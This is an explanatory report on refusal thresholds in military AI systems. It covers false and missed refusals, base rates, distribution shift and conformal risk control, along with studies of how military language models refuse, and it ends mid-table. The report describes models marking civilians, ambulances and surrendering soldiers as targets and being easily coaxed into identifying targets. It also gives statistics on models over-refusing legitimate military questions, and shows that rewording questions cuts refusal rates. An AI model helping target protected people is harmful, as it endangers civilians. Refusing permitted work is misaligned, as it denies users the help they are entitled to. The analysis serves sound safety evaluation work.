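# Refusal thresholds in combat AI when conditions change or the enemy deceives

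## What a refusal threshold is and what its error rates promise

A refusal threshold is the score at or above which a military AI system refuses an order or declines to engage a target. The system scores each order or target, giving higher scores to those that look more like ones it should refuse. If the score is below the threshold, the system acts. Developers choose the threshold using a calibration set of labelled examples kept apart from the training data, so that the system's rates of refusing when it should act and acting when it should refuse both stay below stated limits.

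The orders at issue are mainly those that would break international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in war. IHL forbids attacks on civilians, the wounded and people who are surrendering. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that plainly violate these rules, and proposals for machines that refuse orders extend the idea to software.

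### From a score to a refusal

A drone's vision system can use a neural network to score an image of a vehicle for each label the network knows. One label can be "protected", covering ambulances, hospitals or people with raised hands. The software withholds the attack if the score for "protected" reaches the threshold. Some parts of such a system exist. The RiotACT (2023), an Australian news site, described a vision tool that detects weapons and red cross and red crescent symbols, and that can tell whether people have raised their hands as if surrendering. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott proposes what amounts to a refusal rule for the plainest cases. Under this proposal, called "minimally-just autonomy", AI averts attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people signalling surrender.

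A language model receives the order as text, and a refusal can happen in two ways. A separate classifier can score the order and block it above a cutoff, much as in the vision case. Or the model can write a refusal itself, because its training made that the most likely reply to such text. A refusal that the model writes has no adjustable cutoff, so developers can change this behavior only through training or instructions. Anyone who wants a score must derive one, for example from the probability that the model assigns to a refusing reply.

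Current commercial models seem to depend on their own refusals rather than on separate classifiers. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), testers asked leading models to mark targets in drone and satellite images. No classifier blocked a request, and refusals by the models were uncommon.

### Refusing and abstaining

A system may refuse an order because it looks unlawful, or abstain because it cannot determine whether the order is lawful. The two call for different responses. If an image clearly shows an ambulance, the system has grounds to refuse, and a sharper image would only confirm them. If the vision system scores a hull in haze at 52% warship and 48% fishing boat, there are grounds to abstain, and another pass of the drone may identify the vessel.

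The theory of abstention is called selective classification. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a pair (h, g), where h assigns a label to the input x and g assigns a confidence score. With a threshold τ, the classifier outputs h(x) when g ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. The refusal rule reverses this inequality because a refusal score measures how unlawful the order looks, while g measures confidence. The share of inputs the classifier answers is called "coverage". For a system that receives orders, the equivalent is the action rate, the share of orders it carries out.

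A system's confidence about what a target is is a poor measure of whether attacking it is lawful. A vision system can be 99% sure that a building is a hospital, and a rule that refuses only when the system is in doubt would not stop the attack. Doubt still matters under the human standard, because rules of engagement require positive identification. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains this as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate. To set a threshold, a developer has to turn "reasonable certainty" into a number. One design uses two cutoffs on the same score. The system carries out orders that score below the lower cutoff, refuses those above the higher one, and passes the rest to a human, which is called deferral.

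The distinction also matters when testers count refusals. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, sorted replies to military questions into refusals on grounds of safety or policy, deflections, and replies in which the model lacked the information to answer. Some of their machine-written questions were unanswerable, such as one about the weaknesses of an unnamed carrier's electronic-warfare suite. On the machine-written set, the model Llama 4 Scout refused 42.8% of questions and lacked the information to answer another 12.1%. Counting both as refusals would have overstated its refusals by more than a quarter.

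### Two errors that trade against each other

A false refusal occurs when the system refuses a lawful order it should have carried out. A missed refusal occurs when it carries out an order it should have refused.

An invented example makes the relation between them exact. Suppose the scores of lawful orders follow a normal distribution with mean 0, the scores of unlawful orders follow one with mean 3, and both have standard deviation 1. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a threshold t:

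- false refusal rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- missed refusal rate = Φ(t − 3)

A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false refusals. The missed refusal rate is then Φ(−1.355), or about 8.8%.

Raising t lowers the false refusal rate but raises the missed refusal rate, so reducing both requires a score that better separates lawful from unlawful orders. If unlawful orders averaged 4 instead of 3, for example, both error rates would be 2.3% at a threshold of 2.

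A developer may convert raw scores into calibrated probabilities, meaning stated probabilities that match how often the event occurs. This makes the scores easier to read, but if the conversion preserves their order, it makes no new pair of error rates available. Rabanser and Papernot reach the same result for selective classifiers. In their experiments, on synthetic data and on vision and language benchmarks, a common rescaling method called temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking of cases. Methods that used richer features of the input, and so could reorder the cases, did better.

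Every method leaves some error, because some inputs do not determine the right answer. If a message orders a strike on a building and contains nothing about who is inside, a lawful order and an unlawful one may be identical, in which case no score computed from the message can be used to distinguish them.

### When unlawful orders are rare

The two error rates alone don't determine how often a refusal is correct. That also depends on the base rate, the share of orders that are unlawful. Suppose, again for illustration, that it is one in 1,000. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are unlawful, and a threshold of 1.645 catches 91 of them. The other 99,900 are lawful, and the system refuses 5% of those, or 4,995. Of its 5,086 refusals, 91 are correct, or 1.8%.

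| Threshold | False refusal rate | Missed refusal rate | Lawful orders refused, per 100,000 orders | Unlawful orders carried out, per 100,000 orders | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15,850 | 2 | 0.6% |
| 1.645 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 4,995 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 2.326 | 1.0% | 25.0% | 999 | 25 | 7.0% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 53.6% | 100 | 54 | 32% |

A test set can hide this. If half the test orders are unlawful, which is a convenient way to build a test, the same system at the same threshold is right in 95% of its refusals.

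The base rate also affects what a refusal means. An order that scores exactly 1.645 has only about one chance in 650 of being unlawful, and the chance reaches one half only at a score of 3.8. Most refusals at the lower threshold are therefore in effect requests for review, which someone has to carry out. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, cite a US figure of roughly 1,000 targets a day generated with AI support in Iran. At that pace the example system would refuse about 50 lawful targets every day and let an unlawful one through about every eleven days. Which of these is worse depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

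Overall accuracy is not very useful here. In the example, 99.99% of the orders the system carries out are lawful, but the figure would be 99.9% even if the system never refused anything.

### What a test report promises

Suppose a test report for this system lists 5% false refusals and 8.8% missed refusals. If these rates hold in use, the system will refuse about 5 in every 100 lawful orders and fail to refuse about 9 in every 100 unlawful ones. This expectation depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and new orders among themselves would not change their joint probability. In practice, the new orders must come from the same source as the old ones. Conformal risk control, a method for picking the threshold, gives a formal guarantee on the expected error under the same assumption.

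The guarantee on error rates no longer holds under distribution shift, when the orders met in use differ from those in the calibration set. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI that supports commanders' decisions, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not necessarily perform well in Russia or Germany.

Even when the assumption holds, the promised error rates are only averages. A false refusal rate of 5% could consist of 1% in daylight, when nine tenths of the orders arrive, and 41% at night. A unit that works at night would then face far more false refusals than the average suggests.

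The measured rate is also an estimate. If the true missed refusal rate is 8.8% and the test contains 322 unlawful orders, the measured rate will usually fall between 6% and 12%. Even if the system refused all 322 randomly drawn unlawful orders, the true rate could still be 0.9%.

Finally, the error rates are only as reliable as the labels marking test orders as lawful or unlawful, and lawyers disagree about hard cases. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) had several annotators check a subset of the questions in *ARMOR 2025*, a test set drawn from US military law and ethics rules, and removed those on which the annotators disagreed. That is sensible for an exam, but the error rates of a threshold tuned on such questions apply only to clear cases.

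### What evidence exists

As far as public records show, no military has fielded a system that refuses unlawful orders at a threshold tuned to stated error rates. The closest thing to a public refusal specification is a disputed contract clause. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document, released after a lawsuit, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says no active contract with the company includes the phrase.

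Whatever its status, the wording would make a poor specification because it gives no rate and does not separate false refusals from correct ones. In the running example, raising the threshold from 1.645 to 3.09 cuts refusals from 5.1% of all orders to 0.15%, but the system then accepts more than half of the unlawful orders.

Better specifications may exist in classified form. Shoker and Dorsey say that the tools militaries already use to select and prioritise targets go into use without transparent testing. They add that AI companies do not test their models on international law before deciding that the models are safe to sell.

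The evidence on refusal thresholds therefore comes from three kinds of proxy. Most of the results on changed conditions and deliberate tampering come from image classifiers. Results on abstention come from selective question answering, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough. Refusals by language models are the closest proxy for refusing an order, and a few studies of them use military material.

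Those studies show how much a measured rate depends on the choice of test questions. Johns and colleagues put 519 multiple-choice questions to 21 models and found few refusals, with GPT-4o close to zero. They had screened the questions for violent content so that keywords would not trigger safety filters. FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for a company that builds military language models, instead asked US Army veterans for realistic questions that a model might consider unsafe. General-purpose models refused outright to answer between 25.8% and 98.2% of the resulting 221 questions. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest rate in that group, yet it was among the models that Johns and colleagues singled out for refusing across many categories. This may be partly because Johns and colleagues counted any reply that did not map to one of the answer options as a refusal.

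The most direct figures for missed refusals come from Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*. They gave eight models 322 requests that openly violated IHL, such as one for ways to disguise fighters as civilians. The models refused between 88.8% and 100% of them, so missed refusals ranged from zero to about 11%. GPT-4o missed 1.2%. Its low error rates on these requests and on the multiple-choice questions may not hold for harder cases, because openly criminal requests and neutral exam questions are the easiest to judge. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines the cases in between by tracking the actions a model selects as a simulated conflict unfolds.

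Results are worse in harder cases. In the Vals AI tests, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reported that about half of the commercial models identified targets as soon as they were asked. Vals AI did not test a deployed weapon system, and it notes that models typically refuse to decide whether to strike.

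A high refusal rate is not evidence of legal judgement either. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of them and complied with the law in 88.5% of its decisions, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% and complied in 92.0%. Li and colleagues go too far in calling refusal and compliance completely decoupled, since the three smallest models had both the fewest refusals and by far the worst compliance. Their geographical breakdown is more persuasive. The commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, and no model refused any set in post-Soviet Eurasia. The violence and the legal dilemmas were comparable, so whatever score lay behind the refusals partly tracked the region.

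## How the error rates drift when conditions change

Developers tune a refusal threshold once, but conditions later change. A unit moves from desert to city, a new drone carries a different camera, or a commander issues new rules of engagement. Each of these is a distribution shift, and such ordinary changes can push both error rates far from their tested values even without deliberate manipulation by an enemy.

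The effect depends on what has changed: the inputs, the mix of lawful and unlawful orders, or the rule that separates the two.

### Changed inputs

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. For example, fog changes the image of an ambulance but not the ambulance's legal protection. Because the system computes its score from the image, fog can change the score and therefore the decision.

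In the running example, where lawful orders score 0 on average and unlawful orders 3, suppose dust on the lens makes ordinary trucks look slightly more like ambulances. Lawful scores rise by 0.5 while the threshold stays at 1.645, so the false refusal rate goes from 5% to 1 − Φ(1.145), or 12.6%. If instead the average lawful score stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows to 1.5, the rate becomes 1 − Φ(1.645/1.5), or 13.6%, and anyone who monitors only the average will miss the change.

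The missed refusal rate drifts in the same way. If smoke hides the markings on protected vehicles and unlawful scores fall by 0.5, the rate rises from 8.8% to Φ(−0.855), or 19.6%. At 1,000 targets a day, one of them unlawful, the system would fail to refuse an unlawful target about every five days instead of every eleven. The 0.5 rise in lawful scores would mean about 126 wrongly refused targets a day instead of 50.

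A modest shift of half a standard deviation has such a large effect because the threshold lies in the tail of the distribution, where a small movement changes the rate by a large factor. That factor is larger for stricter thresholds. At a threshold of 3.09, the same rise in lawful scores increases false refusals from 0.1% to 0.48%, nearly a fivefold increase, compared with two and a half times at 1.645.

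The rates can also drift when no single image looks new. A system with false refusal rates of 1% by day and 41% at night averages 5% if nine tenths of its orders arrive by day. If the unit starts fighting at night and half its orders arrive after dark, the average rises to 21%, although the system treats each image as it did before.

### A changed mix of lawful and unlawful orders

Suppose the share of unlawful orders rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, while the distribution of scores within the lawful and unlawful groups stays the same. Both error rates also stay the same, because each is measured within one group. But out of 100,000 orders, the system now carries out 88 unlawful ones instead of 9, and 15.6% of its refusals are correct instead of 1.8%. A commander who watched only the two error rates would miss the tenfold rise in unlawful strikes.

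Calibrated probabilities do become wrong in this case. An order that scores 1.645 used to have about one chance in 650 of being unlawful, and now has about one in 65. This matters if the system applies its cutoff to a probability rather than to the score itself. If it refuses any order that is more likely unlawful than not, the equivalent cutoff score is 3.8 under the old mix and about 3.0 under the new one. A system that still used the old conversion from scores to probabilities would therefore act on orders scoring between about 3.0 and 3.8, which it should refuse under its own rule.

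### A changed rule

Rules of engagement are a military's own directives on when it may use force, and they are often stricter than the law requires. New rules can forbid a type of attack that was permitted the day before, which changes the right answers even though the images and the scores stay the same.

Suppose new rules forbid bridge strikes, which made up 1% of the orders the old rules permitted. Developers built the score under the old rules, so bridge strikes still score like any other permitted order, and the system carries out 95% of them. Out of 100,000 orders, the system should now refuse 1,099: 100 that the old rules already forbade and 999 bridge strikes. It carries out 9 of those 100 and 949 of the bridge strikes, so its missed refusal rate rises from 8.8% to 87%. Its false refusal rate stays at 5%.

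Loosening a rule barely changes the overall figures. If new rules permit half of what the old ones forbade, 50 orders in 100,000 become permitted, but the system still refuses about 46 of them. The soldiers who give those orders face a false refusal rate of 91%, while the overall rate rises only from 5.00% to 5.04%.

Moving the threshold does not solve the bridge problem. At a threshold of −1.355, the system would catch 91% of bridge strikes but would also refuse 91% of the orders that are still permitted. The developer has to change the score, for instance by adding a separate check for bridges.

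### When a new threshold repairs the damage

The table gives the error rates in the example before and after developers move the threshold to bring false refusals back to 5%.

| What changes | False refusals at 1.645 | Missed refusals at 1.645 | Threshold that restores 5% false refusals | Missed refusals at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0% | 8.8% | 1.645 | 8.8% |
| Lawful scores rise by 0.5 | 12.6% | 8.8% | 2.145 | 19.6% |
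| Spread of lawful scores grows to 1.5 | 13.6% | 8.8% | 2.467 | 29.7% |
| Unlawful scores fall by 0.5 | 5.0% | 19.6% | 1.645 | 19.6% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 12.6% | 3.2% | 2.145 | 8.8% |
| All scores halve | 0.05% | 61.4% | 0.82 | 8.8% |

When all scores rise or halve together, they lose calibration. The old threshold performs badly, and any probabilities based on the scores are wrong. But the ranking of orders does not change, so a new threshold restores both original error rates.

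The other shifts make the scores of lawful and unlawful orders overlap more, so the scores rank orders less well, and restoring one error rate to its original value leaves the other higher than it was. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen unlawful order scores higher than a randomly chosen lawful one. It starts at 98.3% and stays there when all scores rise or halve. It falls to 96.1% when the groups move 0.5 closer, and to 95.2% when lawful scores spread out. If the average unlawful score dropped from 3 to 1, the AUROC would be 76%, and keeping missed refusals at 8.8% would mean refusing 64% of all lawful orders. Reweighting the calibration data towards the new conditions can improve the choice of threshold, but it does not change the order of the scores.

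Calibration and ranking can even move in opposite directions. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared ways of predicting which of its answers were wrong. One score combined two measures of the network's confidence, and another added a measure of how far an image lay from typical images of its predicted class. The added measure cut calibration error, the average difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.0261 to 0.0192. But ranking worsened, with the AUROC for detecting errors falling from 0.924 to 0.881. Among the 5,000 most trusted test images, wrong answers rose from 8 to 34. The calibration gain is small enough to be noise. The ranking loss is far larger than chance variation between test images would produce, though it comes from a single trained network.

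A developer who checked only calibration would have chosen the worse score. So well-calibrated probabilities in a new theatre are not evidence that the refusal threshold still works there.

### Experiments on corrupted images and another hospital

The most direct measurements of this drift come from image classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. Rabanser and Papernot compare each classifier with an ideal version that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If a classifier is right on a share a of all inputs and answers a share c of them, the ideal accuracy is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a. With this ranking, a classifier that is right on 90% of all inputs could answer 80% of them without error, or 95% with 94.7% accuracy. The selective-classification gap Δ(c) is the ideal accuracy minus the accuracy the classifier achieves.

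They show that the gap measured on test data is, with high probability, at most the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise, from inputs that do not determine the right answer
- approximation error, from a model too simple to learn the best rule
- ranking error, from a score that puts cases in the wrong order
- statistical noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of test cases grows
- a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift

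The breakdown helps a developer decide what to fix, but the terms are not independent. Shift usually harms both calibration and ranking, so some of its damage could be counted under ranking error. The gap also weights all mistakes equally. A military user would care a great deal whether a mistake was a false refusal or a missed refusal, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that weighting mistakes unequally would require a different bound.

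Recalibration cannot narrow the gap if it keeps the scores in the same order. Temperature scaling always keeps that order when there are only two labels, such as "refuse" and "act", though it can reorder a few cases when there are three or more.

In Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), temperature scaling cut a small network's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 on photographs in 100 classes, but it reduced the gap, averaged over all action rates, only from 0.086 to 0.085. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks, which changed the ranking as temperature scaling did not, reduced the gap to 0.065.

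To test shift, Rabanser measured a classifier's gap on CIFAR-10C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, including motion blur, fog, snow and sensor noise, at five levels of severity. The corruption does not change what an image shows, so this is covariate shift. The gap is how far accuracy on the images the classifier chose to answer falls short of the ideal. It averaged 0.4 percentage points on clean images and 10.6 points at the highest severity.

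Some of that increase occurs because corruption makes the classifier wrong more often. With more wrong answers to sort, a ranking of the same quality leaves a larger gap. A purely random ranking leaves an average gap of −a ln a, where a is the classifier's accuracy, which is about 5 points at 95% accuracy and 31 points at 60%.

Even so, the ranking itself almost certainly got worse. The random gap can't exceed 36.8 points at any accuracy, so the gap at the highest severity is at least 29% of the random gap. On clean images, the gap is about 8% of the random gap, assuming the 95% accuracy typical of such networks. Abstention still removed some errors from heavily corrupted images, but much less reliably.

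In the other test, which used a natural shift, Rabanser trained a classifier to detect cancer in tissue images and tested it on images from a different hospital. The shift again contributed to the gap. A change of hospital is closer than artificial noise to what a military system would face, because nobody designed the differences between the slides. Ovadia and colleagues had already reported in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that many measures of model uncertainty deteriorate under shift.

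These results concern a classifier's confidence in its label, and a score for how unlawful an order looks could hold up better or worse. Even so, a system tends to lose accuracy and the ability to recognise its own errors at the same time, so abstention is least dependable in the conditions that call for it most.

### What a certified threshold covers

Statistical certificates do not prevent this drift. Gogulapati makes clear that *ShiftGuard* contains no experiment on shift, but the paper does show how a certified threshold performs when conditions stay the same. Using 1,000 labelled calibration images, Gogulapati chose a threshold that kept the error rate among accepted answers below 5%, with 95% confidence. On 10,000 test images, the classifier answered 84.8%, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong.

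The certificate holds only if calibration images and later images are independent draws from the same population. The difference between 2.05% and 5% leaves some room for drift, but that room is a by-product of a cautious method and comes with no guarantee. Gogulapati adds that a classifier's accuracy can change even on a new test set collected in nominally the same way.

A new certificate also needs new labelled data. Gogulapati's guarantee covers 315 candidate rules at once, so certifying a 5% error limit takes at least 171 accepted examples with no errors. A developer who fixed one rule in advance would need 59. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores could not be certified at that limit, and a system using either one would have had to abstain on everything.

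This form of certificate limits the error rate among the orders the system accepts, so when unlawful orders are rare, a system that never refuses would pass easily. A useful certificate for a refusal threshold would have to limit the missed refusal rate, meaning the share of unlawful orders that the system accepts, and this requires labelled examples of unlawful orders.

### How long a threshold lasts

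Many shifts are gradual, so the question is when to retune. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined AI systems that detect network intrusions and malware. They found distributional shift in standard datasets for both tasks, and that the age of the data matters as well as its quality. If only recent data are useful, there is less to train on, which limits how good the system can become.

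Steier and colleagues recommend testing a system on different segments of a dataset to estimate how fast the data lose their value. The resulting decay rate gives a shelf life, after which the system needs complete retraining. In the running example, if lawful scores rose by 0.1 a month, the false refusal rate would pass 10% after about three and a half months. A developer could include that date in the test report.

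Cyber data are an imperfect guide to natural drift, since malware writers change their code partly to avoid detection. The content of a shift matters as much as its size. In *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, Alalawi tested three intrusion detectors on two public benchmarks. All three were well calibrated when training and test data came from the same distribution, with a calibration error of at most 0.03. Under shift, the outcome depended on what the shift contained.

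Steier and colleagues also recommend standard statistical tests for detecting shift, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. The test needs no labels, so it suits field use. Applied to refusal scores, it would protect mainly against wrongly refusing lawful orders. If lawful scores rose by 0.5, the largest difference would be about 0.2, and a few hundred orders from before and after the change would normally be enough to detect it.

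If the scores of unlawful orders fall by 0.5, the missed refusal rate more than doubles. But only one order in 1,000 is unlawful, so the difference across all orders is about 0.0002, and detecting it would take tens of millions of orders. A change in the rules does not affect the scores, so no test on the scores can detect it. To detect either failure, a unit would have to regularly run known examples of forbidden orders through the system.

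### Two tests of military language models

Language models' refusal rates also change with the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues found rates of up to 98.2% on their veterans' questions, while Johns and colleagues found at most 1.7% on their doctrine questions. A military model should answer the questions in both sets, so both rates measure something like false refusals, though neither set contains real orders.

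Some of the difference could come from the choice of models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest rate on the veterans' questions, and it is not among the models Johns and colleagues list. But DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 Mini appear in both studies, as do two other model families, although the exact versions may differ.

| Model | Refused, veterans' questions | Refused, doctrine questions |
|---|---|---|
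| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.7% | 0% |
| Llama 4 | 42.7% (Scout), 52.5% (Maverick) | 0.4% (listed as "17B") |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.9% (Flash), 60.3% (Pro) | 0% (version not specified) |

Almost all of the gap between the two headline figures for GPT-5 Mini comes from a change of test. Differences in scoring do not explain it, since the broad definition of a refusal that Johns and colleagues used would raise their rates. FitzGerald and colleagues first searched replies for typical refusal phrases and then had a language model classify the matches. When they compared three language models as judges, each pair agreed on at least 98.6% of cases.

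The questions are the most likely cause, because one team sought out provocative questions and the other screened out violent ones. The formats also differ, and picking option A, B or C about a rule is a milder request than writing an answer about a weapon or an attack.

Changes in wording alone can greatly affect refusal rates. FitzGerald and colleagues had three language models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the best 1,500. Refusals fell for every general-purpose model, from 25.8% to 8.9% for DeepSeek R1 and from 80.8% to 30.1% for Cohere's Command R+. The models that refused most on the originals still tended to refuse most on the variations, with a correlation above 0.9.

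The ranking was less stable on a separate set of 1,047 questions that a language model wrote from a list of 62 military topics. Command R+ refused only 27.6% of these, but Claude 4.5 Opus's refusal rate rose from 45.1% to 76.8%. A buyer who compared models on the machine-written set could easily pick the wrong one for the veterans' questions.

The choice of model still matters a great deal when the questions are provocative. On the veterans' questions, the highest refusal rate among general-purpose models was almost four times the lowest, while on the doctrine questions the rates differed by less than two points. A model's settings also affect its refusal rate. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the veterans' questions with its reasoning mode off and 83.3% with it on. A software update that changed such a default could double the refusal rate on the same questions.

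Neither study gives the refusal rate a unit would see, because that depends on how often its soldiers ask each type of question. Suppose 5% of their questions resemble the provocative ones in the veterans' set and the rest resemble the doctrine set. GPT-5 Mini would then refuse about 4.7% of all questions and DeepSeek R1 about 2.5%. If half the questions were provocative, the figures would be 47% and 14%. GPT-5 Mini refuses less often than DeepSeek R1 on doctrine questions alone, but more often once provocative questions exceed about 2% of the total.

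## How conformal risk control sets a threshold

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to choose a threshold whose expected error on the next case is at most a target α. The guarantee holds however good or bad the score is, but it requires the examples and the next case to be exchangeable, so the shifts described above can break it.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) builds on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, with a guarantee on coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label. Conformal risk control extends the guarantee to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The paper's experiments use images and ordinary questions, so the military figures below continue the invented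 example.

### The calculation

To limit missed refusals, a developer would:

1. collect n labelled unlawful orders that played no part in training, and compute the refusal score of each
2. go through the possible thresholds and, at each one, give an order a loss of 1 if the system would carry it out and 0 if it would refuse
3. compute the adjusted average loss at each threshold, (n × average loss + B)/(n + 1), where B is the largest possible loss, here 1
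4. choose the highest threshold at which the adjusted average is at most α

That threshold is the most permissive of those that qualify. If none qualifies, the system has to refuse everything.

The formula treats the next order as one more example with the worst possible loss. With 99 unlawful orders and a target of 5%, the condition is (misses + 1)/100 ≤ 0.05, so the system may miss at most four. The developer therefore sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores. In the running example, where unlawful scores average 3 and lawful scores average 0, a system with a threshold of 1.355 misses 5% of unlawful orders and refuses 8.8% of lawful ones.

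A simpler rule would accept any threshold that misses at most 5% of the calibration examples. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this does not quite control the true rate, because the measured rate is a noisy estimate of it. With 20 examples, the simpler rule allows one miss, and the true missed refusal rate would average 2/21, or 9.5%. The adjusted rule allows no misses, which lowers the average to 4.8%.

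Low targets need many examples. Even if the threshold misses none of the n unlawful orders, the adjusted average is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19 unlawful orders and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. The 322 openly unlawful requests that Mavi and colleagues used could not support a target below 0.31%. A low target also leads to more refusals of lawful orders. In the running example, a threshold that misses 0.1% of unlawful orders refuses 53.6% of lawful ones.

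The method is not much more cautious than necessary. If no two scores are equal, the true rate averages at least α − 1/(n + 1). *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact gap between the average rate and the target, which exists because the number of allowed misses must be whole. With 30 examples and a 5% target, the average rate is 3.2%. Ties can widen the gap, so a language model that rates orders from 1 to 10 would suit the method less well than one that gives a continuous score.

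### Why exchangeability is enough

The next unlawful order and the 99 calibration orders make 100 orders in total. Under exchangeability, the new order's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The system misses the new order only if its score is below the fifth lowest of the 99 calibration scores, which puts it among the five lowest of the 100. The probability of that is 5/100.

For other losses, the proof of Angelopoulos and colleagues uses an imaginary threshold, computed from all n + 1 losses including the unknown one:

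- The imaginary threshold keeps the average of the n + 1 losses at or below α.
- It does not depend on which of the n + 1 orders is the new one. By exchangeability, the new order's expected loss at this threshold is therefore also at most α.
- The real threshold is at least as strict, because the developer assumed the worst loss, B, for the new order.
- A stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the real threshold is at most α too.

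This argument holds even if the score is poor. If lawful and unlawful orders had the same distribution of scores, the method would still catch 95% of unlawful orders, but it would also refuse about 95% of lawful ones. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in tumour detection, where imposing a low false negative rate on a model that has already been trained can produce many false positives. They reduced the false positives by including the threshold calculation in the model's training, which changes the scores.

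### When some errors are worse than others

Some missed refusals do more harm than others, so a developer could set the loss to the number of civilians an order would put at risk. The upper limit on the loss, B, then becomes important. If B is 200 and there are 999 examples, the adjusted average is at least 0.2 civilians per unlawful order, even if the system missed no refusals in calibration. Without an upper limit, the method cannot choose a threshold.

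In tests, conformal risk control has kept the average of such graded losses close to the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a tumour-detection model on 1,000 images. The loss was the share of tumour pixels missed, and the target was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. In a question-answering test with 2,500 calibration examples and a target of 30%, the loss averaged 29.96%.

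With few examples, the method can leave more of the permitted error unused. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, compute the unused part for each possible sample and redistribute it, producing a rule that is never more cautious than the original. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 50 calibration examples and a target of 15%, the average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the system's answers became more specific, averaging 8.92 candidate labels instead of 10.77. A developer who counts missed refusals on 99 examples would gain nothing from this rule, because the expected rate is already exactly 5%.

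An average can also hide rare disasters. Yeh and colleagues extended the method to conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in a chosen fraction of cases with the highest losses. This would help if the loss measured civilian harm, but it adds nothing when the loss only records whether the system missed a refusal. The average over the worst 10% of cases is then ten times the missed refusal rate, up to a maximum of 1.

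### An unlucky calibration set

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Each set gives a threshold with its own true missed refusal rate. If the n examples are independent draws from one population and the scores are continuous, that rate follows a Beta distribution with mean α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2) when α(n + 1) is a whole number. With 99 examples and α = 5%, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points.

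Suppose 100 units each calibrated the same system on their own 99 orders. About 44 would have a true rate above 5%, nine or ten above 8%, and two or three above 10%. A unit with a bad threshold would keep it for every later order, so its errors would not average out over time. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the general point that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of true rates across calibration sets, and that the tail determines how often an unlucky calibration set occurs.

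With more calibration examples, the true error rate is usually closer to the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 examples for most purposes. At a 10% target, that many typically keeps the true error rate between 8% and 12%.

Another solution is a high-probability guarantee, under which the true error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) provides one for losses that fall as the system becomes more cautious. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removes that restriction by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the true error rate exceeds α. The developer may use a threshold only if the calibration data reject that hypothesis.

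The more thresholds a developer tests, the more likely it is that an unsafe one will pass by chance. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. This is why Gogulapati's certificate, which covered many rules at once, needed more accepted examples than a certificate for one fixed rule. *Learn then Test* also describes a procedure that needs no correction if the developer fixes the order of the thresholds in advance. The developer starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step until a test fails.

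The table compares the two kinds of guarantee for a 5% limit on missed refusals.

| Labelled unlawful orders | Misses allowed, average guarantee | Standard deviation of the true rate | Misses allowed, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
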